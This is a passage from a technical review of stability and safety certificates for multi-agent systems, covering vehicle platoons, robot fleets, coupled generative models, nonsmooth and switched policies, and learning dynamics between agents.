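With reuse, the time hardly depends on the number of agents. Most of the 1,108 seconds for the 50-vehicle platoon was spent on training, and verification took about 47 seconds. For the 20 drones, whose states have more variables, verification took 791 seconds. Reuse saves less time when an existing fleet grows. When five vehicles joined a verified platoon of five, reuse cut verification time from 236 to 61 seconds, but retraining took so long that the total time fell by only 12%.

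Zhou and colleagues also made a vehicle's speed swing up and down in a 15-second cycle and measured how the swing passed from one vehicle to the next. A gain above 1 means that a follower's speed varies more than that of the vehicle ahead. These are the largest gains between neighbours:

| Policy | Swing of 4 m/s | Swing of 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0011 | 4.6056 |
| Trained with Zhang and colleagues' certificates | 0.9954 | 1.1157 |
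| Trained with the vector Lyapunov function | 0.9931 | 0.9932 |

Small differences in gain compound over a long platoon. If every pair of vehicles had a gain of 1.1157, the swing would be nine times as large after twenty vehicles. With a gain of 0.9932, it would shrink to 71% of its original size after fifty. The original policy looked almost acceptable in the milder test, so a test at one amplitude is weak evidence of how a policy will behave at another.

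The proof bounds V, not the ratio between two vehicles' speeds, so the speed test is a separate check. The platoon also includes human drivers, whom Zhou and colleagues represent with a standard car-following model. The humans can't be retrained, so their reactions must already satisfy the inequality for some choice of V and gains. The proof applies to real traffic only to the extent that the model matches how people drive.

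### Collision avoidance and changing neighbours

String stability does not prevent collisions, and robots that move around do not keep the same neighbours. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, address both problems by giving each robot a barrier function hᵢ as well as a Lyapunov function. The barrier condition has a table of its own:

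dhᵢ/dt ≥ sum of μᵢⱼhⱼ over robot i and its neighbours

The coefficient on a robot's own h may be negative, but the coefficients on its neighbours' h must be at least zero. At the edge of robot i's safe set, hᵢ is zero, so its own term in the sum is zero. If the neighbours are safe, their terms are at least zero, so hᵢ cannot fall. This is Nagumo's condition applied to every robot at once.

Away from the edge, the table makes the rate at which a robot's h may fall depend on its neighbour's h. Suppose a robot has h = 1, with a coefficient of −1 on its own h and 0.2 on its neighbour's. Its h may fall at up to 0.6 per second if the neighbour has plenty of room (h = 2), and at up to 1 per second if the neighbour is at its limit (h = 0).

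The Lyapunov half of the certificate still holds when a robot's neighbours change. Each Vᵢ depends only on its own robot's state, so it doesn't jump when another robot comes into range. When a neighbour leaves, a non-negative term drops out of the condition. The remaining condition is stricter, so the original table still gives a valid bound.

The barrier half is less secure. Each hᵢ takes the states of the nearest robots, up to a fixed number, with a constant placeholder in any empty slot. When a robot comes into range, its state immediately replaces the placeholder, so hᵢ can jump. The GCBF+ theorem assumes there are no such jumps, but the 2026 definition does not, so the safety proof holds between changes of neighbours but not necessarily across them. The allowance for modelling errors also has a gap. It uses the largest error at the grid points and, unlike the 2025 version, adds nothing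 for the states between them.

In simulation, four robots that could sense 2 metres around them stayed in formation and avoided collisions while crossing a 20-metre course with three obstacles. Their smallest clearance from an obstacle averaged 27 centimetres with graph networks and 11 centimetres with ordinary networks.

The results for platoons were more mixed. Compared with the original policy, certification increased tracking error by 12% (from 0.384 to 0.429) and improved the average time to collision by 2% (from 27.4 to 27.9 seconds). Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept their current speeds. A version whose certificates ignored the other vehicles had a tracking error of 0.435 and an average time to collision of 24.0 seconds. The average is a poor measure of the closest encounter, which the barrier function is meant to constrain.

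Without reuse, training and verification took 2,223 seconds for three vehicles and 7,207 seconds for six, and did not finish for 30. With reuse, Zhou and colleagues report that the time stays at 2,223 seconds for 3, 30 and 300 vehicles, because only the three-vehicle case is computed.

### When reuse is valid

The reuse theorem in both papers by Zhou's group requires each agent in the new fleet to match a different agent in the verified one. This is impossible if the new fleet is larger, so the theorem as written cannot extend a certificate from 3 vehicles to 300. The 2025 condition is easy to adapt because each row sum concerns only one agent. It is therefore enough to match one neighbourhood at a time, as Zhang and colleagues do, and many vehicles can match the same verified neighbourhood. Zhou and colleagues also prove that if the existing vehicles don't react to a new follower, only the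 follower's own condition needs to be checked.

The 2026 stability condition is harder to extend, because it concerns the table as a whole. It requires every eigenvalue of the table to have a negative real part, which guarantees that some weighted sum of the Vᵢ falls. Consider a line of agents that each reduce their own value at a rate of 1 and pick up 0.6 of each neighbour's:

dVᵢ/dt ≤ −Vᵢ + 0.6(Vᵢ₋₁ + Vᵢ₊₁)

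The condition holds for lines of up to four agents but fails for five, even though every neighbourhood in the five-agent line also occurs in the four-agent line. Reuse would be safe at any length if every row sum were at or below a fixed negative number, which is the continuous-time form of the small-gain condition.

The weighted sum can also hide growth along a platoon. If each vehicle reduces its own value at a rate of 0.4 and picks up 0.5 of its predecessor's, the eigenvalue condition holds at every length, but a steady disturbance may still grow by a factor of 1.25 per vehicle. The weights offset this growth by shrinking along the line, so the vehicle twenty places back has less than 1/87 of the leader's weight. The 2026 certificate therefore does not imply string stability, unlike the 2025 one.

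Every version of reuse needs agents that are nearly identical. Some variation is possible if the equations of motion are affine in the vehicle's parameters. Each possible vehicle is then a weighted average of extreme ones, and checking the extremes covers all the others, provided that V is convex. For example, an engineer could fit the last layer of the vehicle model to data from several kinds of truck, verify the extreme cases, and accept a new truck without further checks if its parameters lie between them. Ten parameters that vary independently already produce 1,024 extreme cases. The method suits a fleet of one manufacturer's robots that all run the same network, but it does not help with a robot that has a different kind of policy or has continued to learn on its own.

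All the results from Zhou's group come from simulations. The 2026 paper leaves delays, outside disturbances and tests on real robots to future work.

### Generative models that influence one another

Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, applies a joint Lyapunov function to generative models that keep adapting inside one institution. The models might share training data or a reward signal, so a change in one can affect the others. Model k has a state Wₖ, a list of numbers that changes according to

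dWₖ/dt = −αWₖ + γ · (sum of Aₖⱼ(Φ − Wⱼ) over the other models j) + noise

Here α is the rate at which a model returns to its reference state on its own, Φ is a target all the models share, γ is the coupling strength, and the table A records which models influence which. Each row of A sums to one.

Nagaraj proves that the group is stable exactly when γ is below α/|λ|, where λ is the eigenvalue of A with the most negative real part. For five models with α = 0.1, the limit is 0.40 if all of them influence each other equally, 0.124 if they form a ring, and 0.10 if one hub exchanges influence with the other four. Above the limit, the group diverges even though each model would return to its reference state on its own.

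The ranking of these networks depends on the sign of the coupling. Nagaraj describes the coupling as a pull towards a mixture of the target and the other models' states, but in the equation it pushes a model down when its neighbour is above the target. Suppose two models have Φ = 0, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.2. If both are at 1, each falls at 0.3 per unit of time. If one is at 1 and the other at −1, the first rises at 0.1 and the second falls at 0.1, so they move further apart. A pull towards the neighbours, as in the consensus protocol, would replace Φ − Wⱼ with Wⱼ − Wₖ, and the group would then be stable at any coupling strength. Before using these limits, an institution would need to know whether its models imitate each other or react against each other.

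The small-gain condition avoids this question because it uses only the size of each influence. As in the proof for platoons, following the largest Wₖ shows that the average motion is stable whenever γ is below α, for any network and influences of either sign. The condition is cautious for the fully connected group, where it gives a limit of 0.10 instead of 0.40. For the hub, it gives the exact limit, while Nagaraj's certificate, a sum of squares, reaches only 0.08.

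"Stable" also means something weaker here than it does for the platoons. The theorem bounds only the models' average squared distance from the reference state. The noise is Gaussian and has no maximum size, so it will eventually push the models past any fixed limit.

Nagaraj acknowledges the other assumptions, which are that the models are linear and identical and that the restoring force is the same in every direction. If Wₖ stood for all of a model's weights, the reference state would be a model with every weight at zero, which would produce nothing useful. Wₖ must therefore be something smaller, such as the weights of a small add-on network or a summary statistic, and nobody has tested whether any such quantity follows the equation. Simulations gave limits of 0.404, 0.120 and 0.100, close to the predicted values, but they confirm only the algebra because they simulated the equation itself.

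Nagaraj also tested monitoring in a simulation of ten uncoupled models, where a hidden bias pushed them all in the same direction and raised each one's V to about 1.66 times its normal level. Alarms on single models, set at twice the normal level, did not go off, but an alarm on their total V, set at 1.5 times its normal level, did. Much of the difference comes from the thresholds, since nine of the ten models would have triggered an alarm set at 1.5 times. Monitoring the total still has an advantage, because independent fluctuations partly cancel in a sum, which makes a tighter threshold practical.

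Applying this to real models would require measuring the gains. Nagaraj proposes estimating α and γ from 90 to 180 days of recorded weights, and checking the coupling by changing the shared target and watching for a response. In simulation, the response took 13 time steps to detect at a coupling of 0.20 and more than 2,000 at 0.05. Nagaraj also describes a cryptographic proof that would let a company show that its coupling table meets the condition without revealing the table. The proof would cover the numbers the company declares, but it would not show that those numbers describe its models correctly.

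Language-model agents that only exchange messages usually keep their weights fixed, so recorded weights would show no coupling. An engineer could instead choose a V for each agent, such as the distance between its numerical answer and a permitted range, then alter one agent's messages and measure how much the other agents' V values change. But the largest measured effect is only a lower bound on the gain, because an untested message might have a larger one, and the small-gain condition needs an upper bound. For a robot, a verifier can obtain an upper bound from the equations of motion and the network's weights, since the inputs are a few numbers with known ranges. For an agent that reads text, the verifier would have to cover every message the agent could receive.

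## Where the smoothness assumption fails for neural policies

Most of the proofs so far assume that some function is smooth enough, and this assumption is the fifth premise of the argument for transfer. But engineers use "smooth" for at least four properties, and a neural policy may have some but not others.

| Property | A function that lacks it | What proofs use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable | ReLU, which has a kink at zero | Calculating dV/dt or dh/dt with the chain rule |
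| Lipschitz | The square root, which is infinitely steep at zero | Ensuring that only one motion leaves each state, and extending a check from one state to its neighbours |
| Continuous | An on/off switch | Ensuring that at least one motion leaves each state |
| Deterministic | A roll of a die | Ensuring that there is a single next state to check |

*Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, a tutorial by Cortés (2009), shows that without a Lipschitz constant, an equation of motion can have more than one solution from the same starting point. Suppose a vehicle's speed is the square root of its distance from its starting point. It can stay at the start forever, because its speed there is zero. It can also wait for any length of time, then move off and be 1 metre away two seconds later. Both motions satisfy the equation at every moment.

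The theorems in earlier sections require different kinds of smoothness. The GCBF+ theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires a continuously differentiable barrier function and locally Lipschitz actions. The discrete-time small-gain proof only compares V at successive steps, so it works even for a discontinuous policy, provided the inequality holds at every state. Zhou and colleagues still assume a locally Lipschitz policy, and this assumption matters when software has checked the inequality only on an approximate model.

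### Kinks do little harm

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, where it has no single slope for the chain rule to use. The usual remedy is the *generalised gradient*, which contains every slope found arbitrarily close to the kink and all weighted averages of those slopes. The barrier condition must then hold for every slope in the set.

The small network for the sloping road has a kink in the middle of the road, where h is 0.8 and the generalised gradient runs from −1 to 1. If a crosswind pushes the vehicle across the middle at 0.25 metres per second, the possible values of dh/dt run from −0.25 to 0.25. With α(h) = h, the condition allows h to fall at up to 0.8 per second, so every slope from −1 to 1 satisfies it.

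Kinks in a certificate don't matter in discrete time, because there are no derivatives to calculate. They cause problems for the 2026 certificates of Zhou and colleagues, who check a condition at intervals and then extend it to continuous time. Their error allowance uses the Lipschitz constants of dV/dt and dh/dt, but these derivatives can jump where a ReLU certificate has a kink. They therefore build their certificates from functions such as softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU.

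### Steepness does more

A policy can be perfectly smooth and still ruin a proof by being steep. When Zhou and colleagues verify a learned policy on a learned model of the dynamics, they add this margin to the condition:

L_V · [ε̂ + ½(L_f + L_f̃)(1 + L_π)|Δ|]

Here ε̂ is the largest model error measured on a grid of states, and |Δ| is the diagonal of one grid cell. No state is further than half a diagonal from a grid point. Over that distance, the true and predicted next states can each change by at most their Lipschitz constants, L_f and L_f̃, times the change in their inputs. Those inputs are the state and the action, and the action can change by at most L_π times the distance, which gives the factor 1 + L_π. Multiplying by L_V turns the bound on the state error into a bound on the error in V.

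Suppose L_V is 2, both dynamics constants are 5, the diagonal is 0.1 and ε̂ is 0.01. A policy that always outputs the same action has L_π = 0 and needs a margin of 1.02. A policy with L_π = 20 needs a margin of 21.02. To bring that back down to 1.02, an engineer would need a grid 21 times finer in every dimension, which in six dimensions means about 86 million times as many points.

The margin limits what the proof can show near the target because it lowers the value that V may have at the next step. At the target, with no disturbance, the condition would require V to be negative, which is impossible, so it fails for any policy and any positive margin. An engineer can get a weaker result by leaving out the margin and treating the model error as an extra disturbance. The bound on the fleet's largest V then rises by the margin divided by ε, the gap between the row sums and 1. If ε is 0.1, the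 bound rises by 10.2 for the constant policy and 210.2 for the steep one.

A constant of 20 can arise in ordinary obstacle avoidance. Suppose a robot approaches an obstacle head-on and swerves left at 1 metre per second if it is left of centre, and right at the same speed if it is right of centre. A network that makes this change of 2 metres per second over 10 centimetres has a constant of 2/0.1 = 20. Training could limit the constant to 2, but the change would then take a metre, and the robot would swerve too gently in the middle of that band. Any continuous policy of this kind also has a position where the sideways speed is zero, and there the robot must brake or hit the obstacle.

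Some systems cannot be brought to their target by any continuous policy. Cortés gives an example with one state variable x and a target at zero. At x = 1, only actions between −2 and 0 move the system towards the target, and at x = 2, only actions between 0 and 2 do. At values of x in between, some negative and some positive actions work, but zero never does. A successful policy must therefore jump from negative to positive actions somewhere between x = 1 and x = 2.

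Overestimating a network's Lipschitz constant also makes the margin larger than it needs to be. The simplest bound on the constant multiplies the constants of the network's layers, so four layers that can each double a change in their input give a bound of 16, even if the true constant is 3. Zhou and colleagues use software that calculates tighter upper bounds, but any remaining overestimate still enlarges the margin.

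### Policies that jump

Many learned policies score every available action and take the one with the highest score. The scores may change smoothly, but the action jumps where the two highest scores tie.

Suppose a policy steers a vehicle left at 1 metre per second when it is right of the middle of the road, and right at the same speed otherwise. Cortés shows that no motion starting from the middle can follow this rule. The vehicle would have to move right, but as soon as it did, it would have to be moving left. A *Filippov solution* avoids this problem by replacing the single velocity at each state with a set. The set contains every velocity the policy uses arbitrarily close to that state, and all averages of those velocities. At the middle, the set runs from −1 to 1, which includes zero, so the vehicle can stay there.

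The averages can take a robot in a direction that its policy never chooses. In another of Cortés's examples, a robot in a square room always moves directly away from the nearest wall at a fixed speed. On a diagonal of the room, two walls are equally near. The rule moves the robot off the diagonal and then immediately back towards it. If the speed is 1 metre per second, the Filippov solution slides along the diagonal at 0.71 metres per second. A robot that starts on the diagonal, 60 centimetres from the centre along each axis, reaches the centre after 1.2 seconds. *Consensus in continuous-time multi-agent systems under discontinuous nonlinear protocols* (2013) uses Filippov solutions and generalised gradients in the same way to analyse discontinuous consensus protocols.

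A real robot's computer picks an action, holds it until the next update, then picks another, which Cortés calls a sample-and-hold solution. The motion is well defined while the action is constant, so the robot always has a next state, even when the policy jumps. But instead of sliding perfectly, the robot *chatters*, switching back and forth across the jump. With 20 updates a second, the vehicle on the level road crosses the middle in steps of 5 centimetres. V = x²/2 falls only if the vehicle starts the step more than 2.5 centimetres from the middle. A discrete-time proof can show that the vehicle ends up within 5 centimetres of the middle, but not that it converges. Faster updates narrow this band and make the motors switch more often.

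The directions of the actions on either side of the jump also matter. When they point towards each other, as on the level road, only one Filippov solution leaves each state. When they point away from each other, as in the swerve around an obstacle, one motion goes left from the centre and another goes right. A proof has to cover both motions, even though a test run shows only one.

Contact with the ground or with other objects causes jumps in the dynamics themselves. Friction reverses direction when a sliding object does, so the force jumps at zero speed. Cortés uses this to explain how a brick on a ramp can come to rest and stay there, which no ordinary solution of the equation allows. An impact is harder to handle because the speed itself jumps. A Filippov solution can't jump, so the proof needs a separate check that V does not rise at the moment of impact. If a robot's V includes half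 its squared speed, a neighbour that bumps it from rest to 1 metre per second instantly raises V by 0.5.

### When a jump meets a kink

With a smooth barrier function h, a jump in the policy is fairly easy to check. At any one state, dh/dt is the dot product of h's gradient and the velocity, so if the velocities on both sides of the jump satisfy the barrier condition, every weighted average of them does too.

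The check can fail if h has a kink in the same place. Suppose a robot must not touch either of two walls that meet at a right angle. Its distances from them are x and y, and h is the smaller of the two. When x is smaller, the policy drives parallel to that wall at 1 metre per second, which reduces y. When y is smaller, it drives parallel to the other wall and reduces x. On either side of the kink, h stays constant, so dh/dt is zero and the condition holds.

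But both actions move the robot towards the line where x = y. Once there, it zigzags along the line, approaching each wall at half a metre per second on average. If it reaches the line 1 metre from each wall, it hits the corner two seconds later. The condition fails only on the line, which has no area, so testing randomly chosen states would almost never find the failure.

*Boolean Composability of Constraints and Control Synthesis for Multi-Robot Systems* (Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt) gives a condition that detects this failure. It pairs every slope in the generalised gradient with every speed in the Filippov set, and each pair must pass. In the corner, the slope for x and the speed that reduces x give dh/dt = −1, which fails once the robot is close enough to the walls. If every pair passes at every state, then every Filippov solution stays in the safe set. The policy doesn't need to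 be continuous, only bounded near each state and measurable, which is a mild technical condition.

These kinks are common because a fleet usually has more than one rule to follow. *Nonsmooth Barrier Functions with Applications to Multi-Robot Systems* explains that engineers can combine rules by taking the minimum of their barrier functions when all the rules must hold, and the maximum when one is enough. Either operation can produce kinks. In *Nonsmooth Control Barrier Function Design of Continuous Constraints for Network Connectivity Maintenance*, Capelli, Sabattini and colleagues (2021) keep a team connected by using λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of its graph Laplacian, as the barrier function. This eigenvalue can have a kink where it meets the next one, and they take care to keep the resulting controller continuous.

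Checking every pair would take a safety filter too long, so the filter designed by Glotfelter and colleagues enforces every rule within a set tolerance of the tightest. With a tolerance of 10 centimetres, a robot 50 centimetres from one wall and 55 from the other must obey the barrier condition for both. This would stop the zigzag before the robot reached the corner, if some action satisfies both conditions.

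They tested the filter on five robots in the Robotarium. Two leaders drove to preset goals while three followers each had to stay near at least one leader, and all five had to avoid each other and two obstacles. The combined barrier function stayed positive throughout. The experiment used a more general version of their theorem that covers rules nested inside other rules, but the paper doesn't prove that version.

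### Neighbours that come and go

The output of a robot's policy can also jump when its list of neighbours changes. For GCBF+, Zhang and colleagues require each neighbour's influence to fade with distance. The value and slope of that influence must both reach zero at the edge of sensing range. One suitable weight is (1 − d²/R²)², where d is the neighbour's distance and R is the range. If the range is 2 metres, a neighbour at 1 metre has a weight of 0.56, and one at 1.9 metres has a weight of 0.01.

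Jumps could still occur inside the range if h took in only the nearest few neighbours and two of them swapped places on the list. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by making the list so long that one more neighbour could not fit within range without a collision. In a safe team, the list can then change only at the edge of the range, where neighbours have no influence. Their software includes every neighbour in range. However, the theorem also requires locally Lipschitz actions. The policy has the same attention design as h, so a new neighbour may make the action jump slightly.

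In the 2026 certificates of Zhou and colleagues, the robots' limited communication capacity sets the length of the list, so one neighbour can replace another on it well inside the range. Suppose the list has room for only the nearest neighbour, and a robot has neighbours 1.00 metre to its left and 1.01 metres to its right. If the neighbour on the right moves 2 centimetres closer, the position on the list switches from −1.00 to 0.99. The input changes by about 100 times the distance the neighbour moved. This ratio grows without limit as the movement past the point of equal distance gets smaller.

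The Lipschitz assumption in that paper allows these jumps because it limits how fast the closed loop may respond to the list, but not how fast the list may change as the robots move. The closed loop can therefore satisfy the assumption and still have no finite Lipschitz constant as a function of the robots' positions. The safety proof covers neither arrivals nor swaps. If h drops from 0.05 to −0.10 when the right-hand neighbour replaces the left-hand one on the list, the robot leaves its certified set at that moment.

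The paper's formula for the force between robots has a similar problem. The force hardly weakens with distance, so it switches on at nearly full strength when a neighbour comes into range. This probably made no difference in the simulations, because they apply a coupling term only when robots are within 10 centimetres of each other, and the smallest distance averaged about 1.27 metres.

Fading weights would close both gaps. Alternatively, a verifier could check that no swap or arrival turns a non-negative h negative, but it would have to cover every pair of lists that can replace each other.

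### Policies that act at random

Some policies draw their actions at random, and noise in the sensors or motors has a similar effect. V may then rise through bad luck, so the condition that it must always fall is too strict. A weaker condition is that the *average* next value of V, over all the possible outcomes, is no higher than its present value. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *supermartingale*. If V is also never negative, then for any level c

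chance that V ever reaches c ≤ (V at the start)/c

If V starts at 1, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If each run is stopped as soon as V reaches 100, the average of V over all runs still can't rise above 1. But if 2% of runs reached 100, they alone would raise the average to at least 2.

The condition allows large increases in V if they are rare. Suppose V halves in 99% of steps and becomes 50 times as large in the other 1%. On average, V is multiplied by 0.995 per step, which satisfies the condition. A 1% risk may be acceptable if V = 100 means that a robot drifts out of its lane, but not if it means that the robot drives into a person.

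The bound also weakens as the fleet grows, unlike the small-gain bound. If each of 100 robots has a 1% chance of failure and they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 63%. If the failures may be dependent, the only safe bound is 100%. To keep the total risk below 1%, each robot's V would have to start at 0.01 instead of 1. Zhou and colleagues cite recent work that trains neural networks to serve as supermartingales, but the network still has to satisfy the condition at every state. The engineer also has to know the probabilities. The policy gives those of its own actions, but the engineer has to assume a distribution for the wind.

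A common type of barrier function for noisy systems doesn't guarantee safety with probability one either, according to a result by So, Clark and Fan cited in *Safe Collective Control under Noisy Inputs and Competing Constraints* (2023). In the usual model of continuous noise, the typical displacement grows with the square root of time. Suppose a policy pushes a robot back from the edge of its safe set at 0.2 metres per second, while noise typically moves it 10 centimetres in a second. In a hundredth of a second, the policy moves the robot 2 millimetres inwards, but the noise moves it about a centimetre either way, so the robot can easily cross the edge.

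Always taking a policy's most likely action removes its randomness, but the chosen action can change abruptly at states where two actions tie for most likely.

### Memory and limited views

A policy that remembers the past can take different actions in what looks like the same state. Suppose a vehicle on a level road steers according to m, a running average of its recent positions:

dx/dt = −m

dm/dt = x − m

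A vehicle that has just crossed the road from left to right might be 10 centimetres right of the middle, with m still at −0.5. It then moves further right at half a metre per second, so x²/2 rises. No proof based on position alone would work, but one that includes the memory does. Let V be half of x² + m². The chain rule gives

dV/dt = −xm + m(x − m) = −m²

which is never positive. The vehicle therefore stays within √(0.1² + 0.5²), or about 51 centimetres, of the middle.

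For a neural policy with memory, the certificate has to include everything the network stores. A small network with 64 memory values adds 64 state variables to each robot. The systems that Vertovec and colleagues verified had at most four state variables in total. A language-model agent's memory includes its whole conversation, which grows with every message.

Part of the state may also be hidden because no sensor measures it. In the stopping-distance example, two robots 5 metres apart could approach each other at up to 4 metres per second. Suppose a robot can measure the distance but not the other robot's speed, which may be up to 2 metres per second. It must then assume the other robot is approaching at top speed and keep its own approach below 2 metres per second, even if the other robot is standing still. It could instead estimate the speed from successive distance measurements, but the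 estimate is another stored value, and the proof needs a limit on its error. Zhou and colleagues cite work that verifies neural policies whose only inputs are measurements of the state. The vehicles in their group's 2026 platoon simulations share their positions and speeds, so this problem doesn't arise there.

Treating hidden state as noise is risky because independent noise partly cancels over time, but a wrong value in memory can push the robot the same way at every step. V may then keep rising even though its average over all possible memories falls, and the 1% bound no longer holds.

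### When rounding changes a word

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it always picks the token with the highest score, it is deterministic in exact arithmetic. In practice, rounding can change the scores slightly between runs.

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) measures how rounding affects two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers made tiny changes to the list of numbers that represents the input and recorded how the model's last internal state before it scores the tokens changed. Most changes had no effect because rounding removed them, but a few caused sudden jumps. The median ratio of output change to input change was exactly zero, while the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million across models and sets of prompts. The jumps were small. In three of the four tests, the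 internal state never moved by more than 0.0004, and in the fourth it moved by up to 0.015.

On this scale, the program behaves like a staircase, with long flat stretches and sudden steps, so a Lipschitz constant calculated for the exact network doesn't describe it. Measurements of steepness can also be inaccurate. In one direction, a single measurement gave over 900, while the exact network's steepness was 615. Averaging about 100 runs with slightly different inputs brought the estimate close to the exact value.

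A robot's policy can usually tolerate tiny jumps inside the network, because they cause tiny jumps in the motor command. A language model, however, chooses between tokens, so a tiny change in their scores can replace a whole word.

Islam and colleagues took the prompt "The capital of France is" and altered the numbers representing it until two tokens had almost equal scores. They then varied this input over a fine grid, by at most 0.00000001 in each of two directions. Around 16% of neighbouring grid points produced different tokens, and the model's choices formed roughly 800 separate regions. In 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, the internal state showed a similar pattern of plateaus and jumps at different scales, so more precise arithmetic narrows the unstable zone around a tie but doesn't remove it.

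Islam and colleagues built this tie on purpose, so their test doesn't show how often ties occur. On their ordinary prompts, the average lead in score made the top token between 1.7 and 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up, which is probably too large a gap for rounding to close. But if even one token in 10,000 were close enough to flip, a 1,000-token reply would have about a 10% chance of containing a flip, and every later token would depend on it. Islam and colleagues suggest that rounding explains the failure rates of 23% to 31% they quote for groups of language-model agents, but their experiments don't test this, since each involves a single model.

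An engineer can make a model always give the same reply to the same input by fixing the hardware, the software and the order in which the computer adds numbers. But when two replies are nearly tied, a slightly different input may still change which one the model gives.

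## Agents that keep learning after they are certified

The proofs so far cover fixed policies. On the sloping road, halving the steering let a vehicle drift out of a strip that the old policy had kept it in. Certifying each retrained policy before use would catch that mistake. But a fleet that keeps changing its policy can fail even if every policy it uses has a valid certificate.

### Two stable policies that fail in alternation

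Suppose two robots carry a load. Under policy A, the first robot's position error becomes twice the second's at each step, and the second's becomes zero. Policy B swaps the roles. Either policy alone removes both errors within two steps. But if the robots start with errors of 1 centimetre each and switch policies at every step, the errors grow. Policy A produces errors of 2 and 0 centimetres, policy B turns these into 0 and 4, and policy A turns those into 8 and 0. After ten steps, one robot is more than 10 metres out of place. If the robots had held each policy for two steps, both errors would have reached zero.

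Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching between stable systems is safe if it is slow enough on average. Each policy has its own Lyapunov function, and the argument needs two numbers. The decay rate r is the rate at which V must fall while a policy runs, so dV/dt ≤ −rV. The jump factor μ is the largest ratio between two policies' functions at the same state. For example, x₁² + 4x₂² and 4x₁² + x₂² never differ by more than a factor of 4. An update doesn't move the robots, but it can change the value of V by that factor. After N updates in T minutes,

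V(T) ≤ μ^N · e^(−rT) · V(0)

The bound shrinks in the long run if the average time between updates is more than (ln μ)/r. With a jump factor μ of 4 and a decay rate r of 0.2 per minute, this is about 7 minutes. Updating every 10 minutes multiplies the bound by 0.54 per cycle, while updating every 5 minutes multiplies it by 1.47, so the guarantee is lost, although the fleet may still behave well.

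Because only the average matters, several updates can come close together if a long enough gap follows. The system still converges, but it may leave its bounds in the meantime, since three quick updates can multiply V by 64. Even one update can put a robot outside the new certified region if that region is V ≤ 1 for each policy. A robot with V = 1 under the old policy may have V = 4 under the new one without having moved. An engineer can avoid this by updating only when V is at most 1/4.

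Updating a fleet of 50 one robot at a time takes it through 49 mixtures of old and new policies, and each mixture needs a certificate. If any single robot's update can multiply the fleet's V by 4, the 7-minute average applies to each update, and the rollout takes nearly six hours. Updating all the robots at once counts as one switch.

*Distributed Leader-Follower Consensus for Uncertain Multiagent Systems with Time-Triggered Switching* (2025) derives the jump factor and decay rate for a team whose neural networks adapt while its communication links change. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) derives a minimum waiting time between switches for linear systems with unknown dynamics. Testing a few periodic update schedules is a poor substitute for such a bound, because a system can converge under every periodic schedule without being uniformly stable under arbitrary ones. *Stability with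 respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) constructs a four-mode system with this property.

Some agents also learn continuously between switches. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, show that this learning lowers the decay rate. If the rate falls from r to r − c, the minimum average time between switches becomes (ln μ)/(r − c). In the example above, a c of 0.1 per minute doubles that time to 14 minutes, and at 0.2 no amount of time is enough. In a simulation without learning, where both modes were stable on their own, their formula gave a minimum of 1.30 seconds between switches, and the system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. Their analysis covers a single agent. They note that when different agents control the learning, the delays and the switching, no agent can check the condition alone.

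### When agents learn from one another

If agents learn in response to each other's behaviour, a change in one agent's policy prompts the others to update theirs. The policies then form a dynamical system of their own, whose state is all the agents' policy parameters. A Lyapunov function for learning has to decrease as those parameters change.

*Potential games* have such a function. In these games, when one agent changes its policy, its own cost changes by exactly as much as a shared quantity, the potential. Suppose that three warehouse robots each choose between two aisles, and a trip takes as many minutes as there are robots in the aisle. An aisle with k robots adds the sum of the numbers from 1 to k to the potential. With all three robots in one aisle, the potential is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If one robot moves to the empty aisle, its trip shortens from 3 minutes to 1 and the potential drops from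 6 to 4. No robot can then save time by moving. Subtracting the minimum of 4 from the potential gives a Lyapunov function for robots that improve their choices one at a time.

But if all three robots react at once, they all move to the empty aisle, find it just as crowded, and move back. Simultaneous learning is safe in a smooth potential game if the steps are small enough. The consensus protocol with two-way links is an example. Each robot reduces half the sum of the squared gaps to its neighbours, and the potential is half the sum of the squared gaps across all links.

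Agents with opposed aims may have no potential. Suppose that x and y describe which side of a corridor two robots favour. One robot wants to be on the opposite side from the other and adjusts x to make f = xy small. The other wants to be on the same side and adjusts y to make f large. If both follow their gradients continuously,

dx/dt = −y

dy/dt = x

The rate of change of x² + y² is −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the pair stays in bounds but never settles, circling the equilibrium at (0, 0) at a constant distance. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) finds a similar conserved quantity in a class of games where each player's parameters affect the outcome through a nonlinear function, and compares the motion to an ideal pendulum.

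Real learning happens in discrete steps, which removes even the bound. When both robots update at once with step size s, each update multiplies x² + y² by 1 + s². With s = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. A smaller step only slows the growth. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that learning in this game diverges at any learning rate, which led researchers to try *optimistic* updates. These predict the next gradient from the last two. With the same step size, they shrink the distance to less than 1% of its starting value in 1,000 steps.

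Taking turns also helps. If the second robot responds to the first one's new x, the quantity x² + y² − sxy stays constant, and with s = 0.1 the distance varies by only about 5%. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a convergence rate for players who take turns. In the corridor game, this rate can only apply to the average of the policies over time, since the policies themselves keep circling. A robot runs its current policy, which a certificate for the average would not cover.

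### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two theorems about Nash equilibria limit what any learning rule can achieve. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

A learning rule is *uncoupled* if a player responds to everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs but not to the other players' payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule can guarantee stable convergence in every game, even if we consider only games with exactly one equilibrium.

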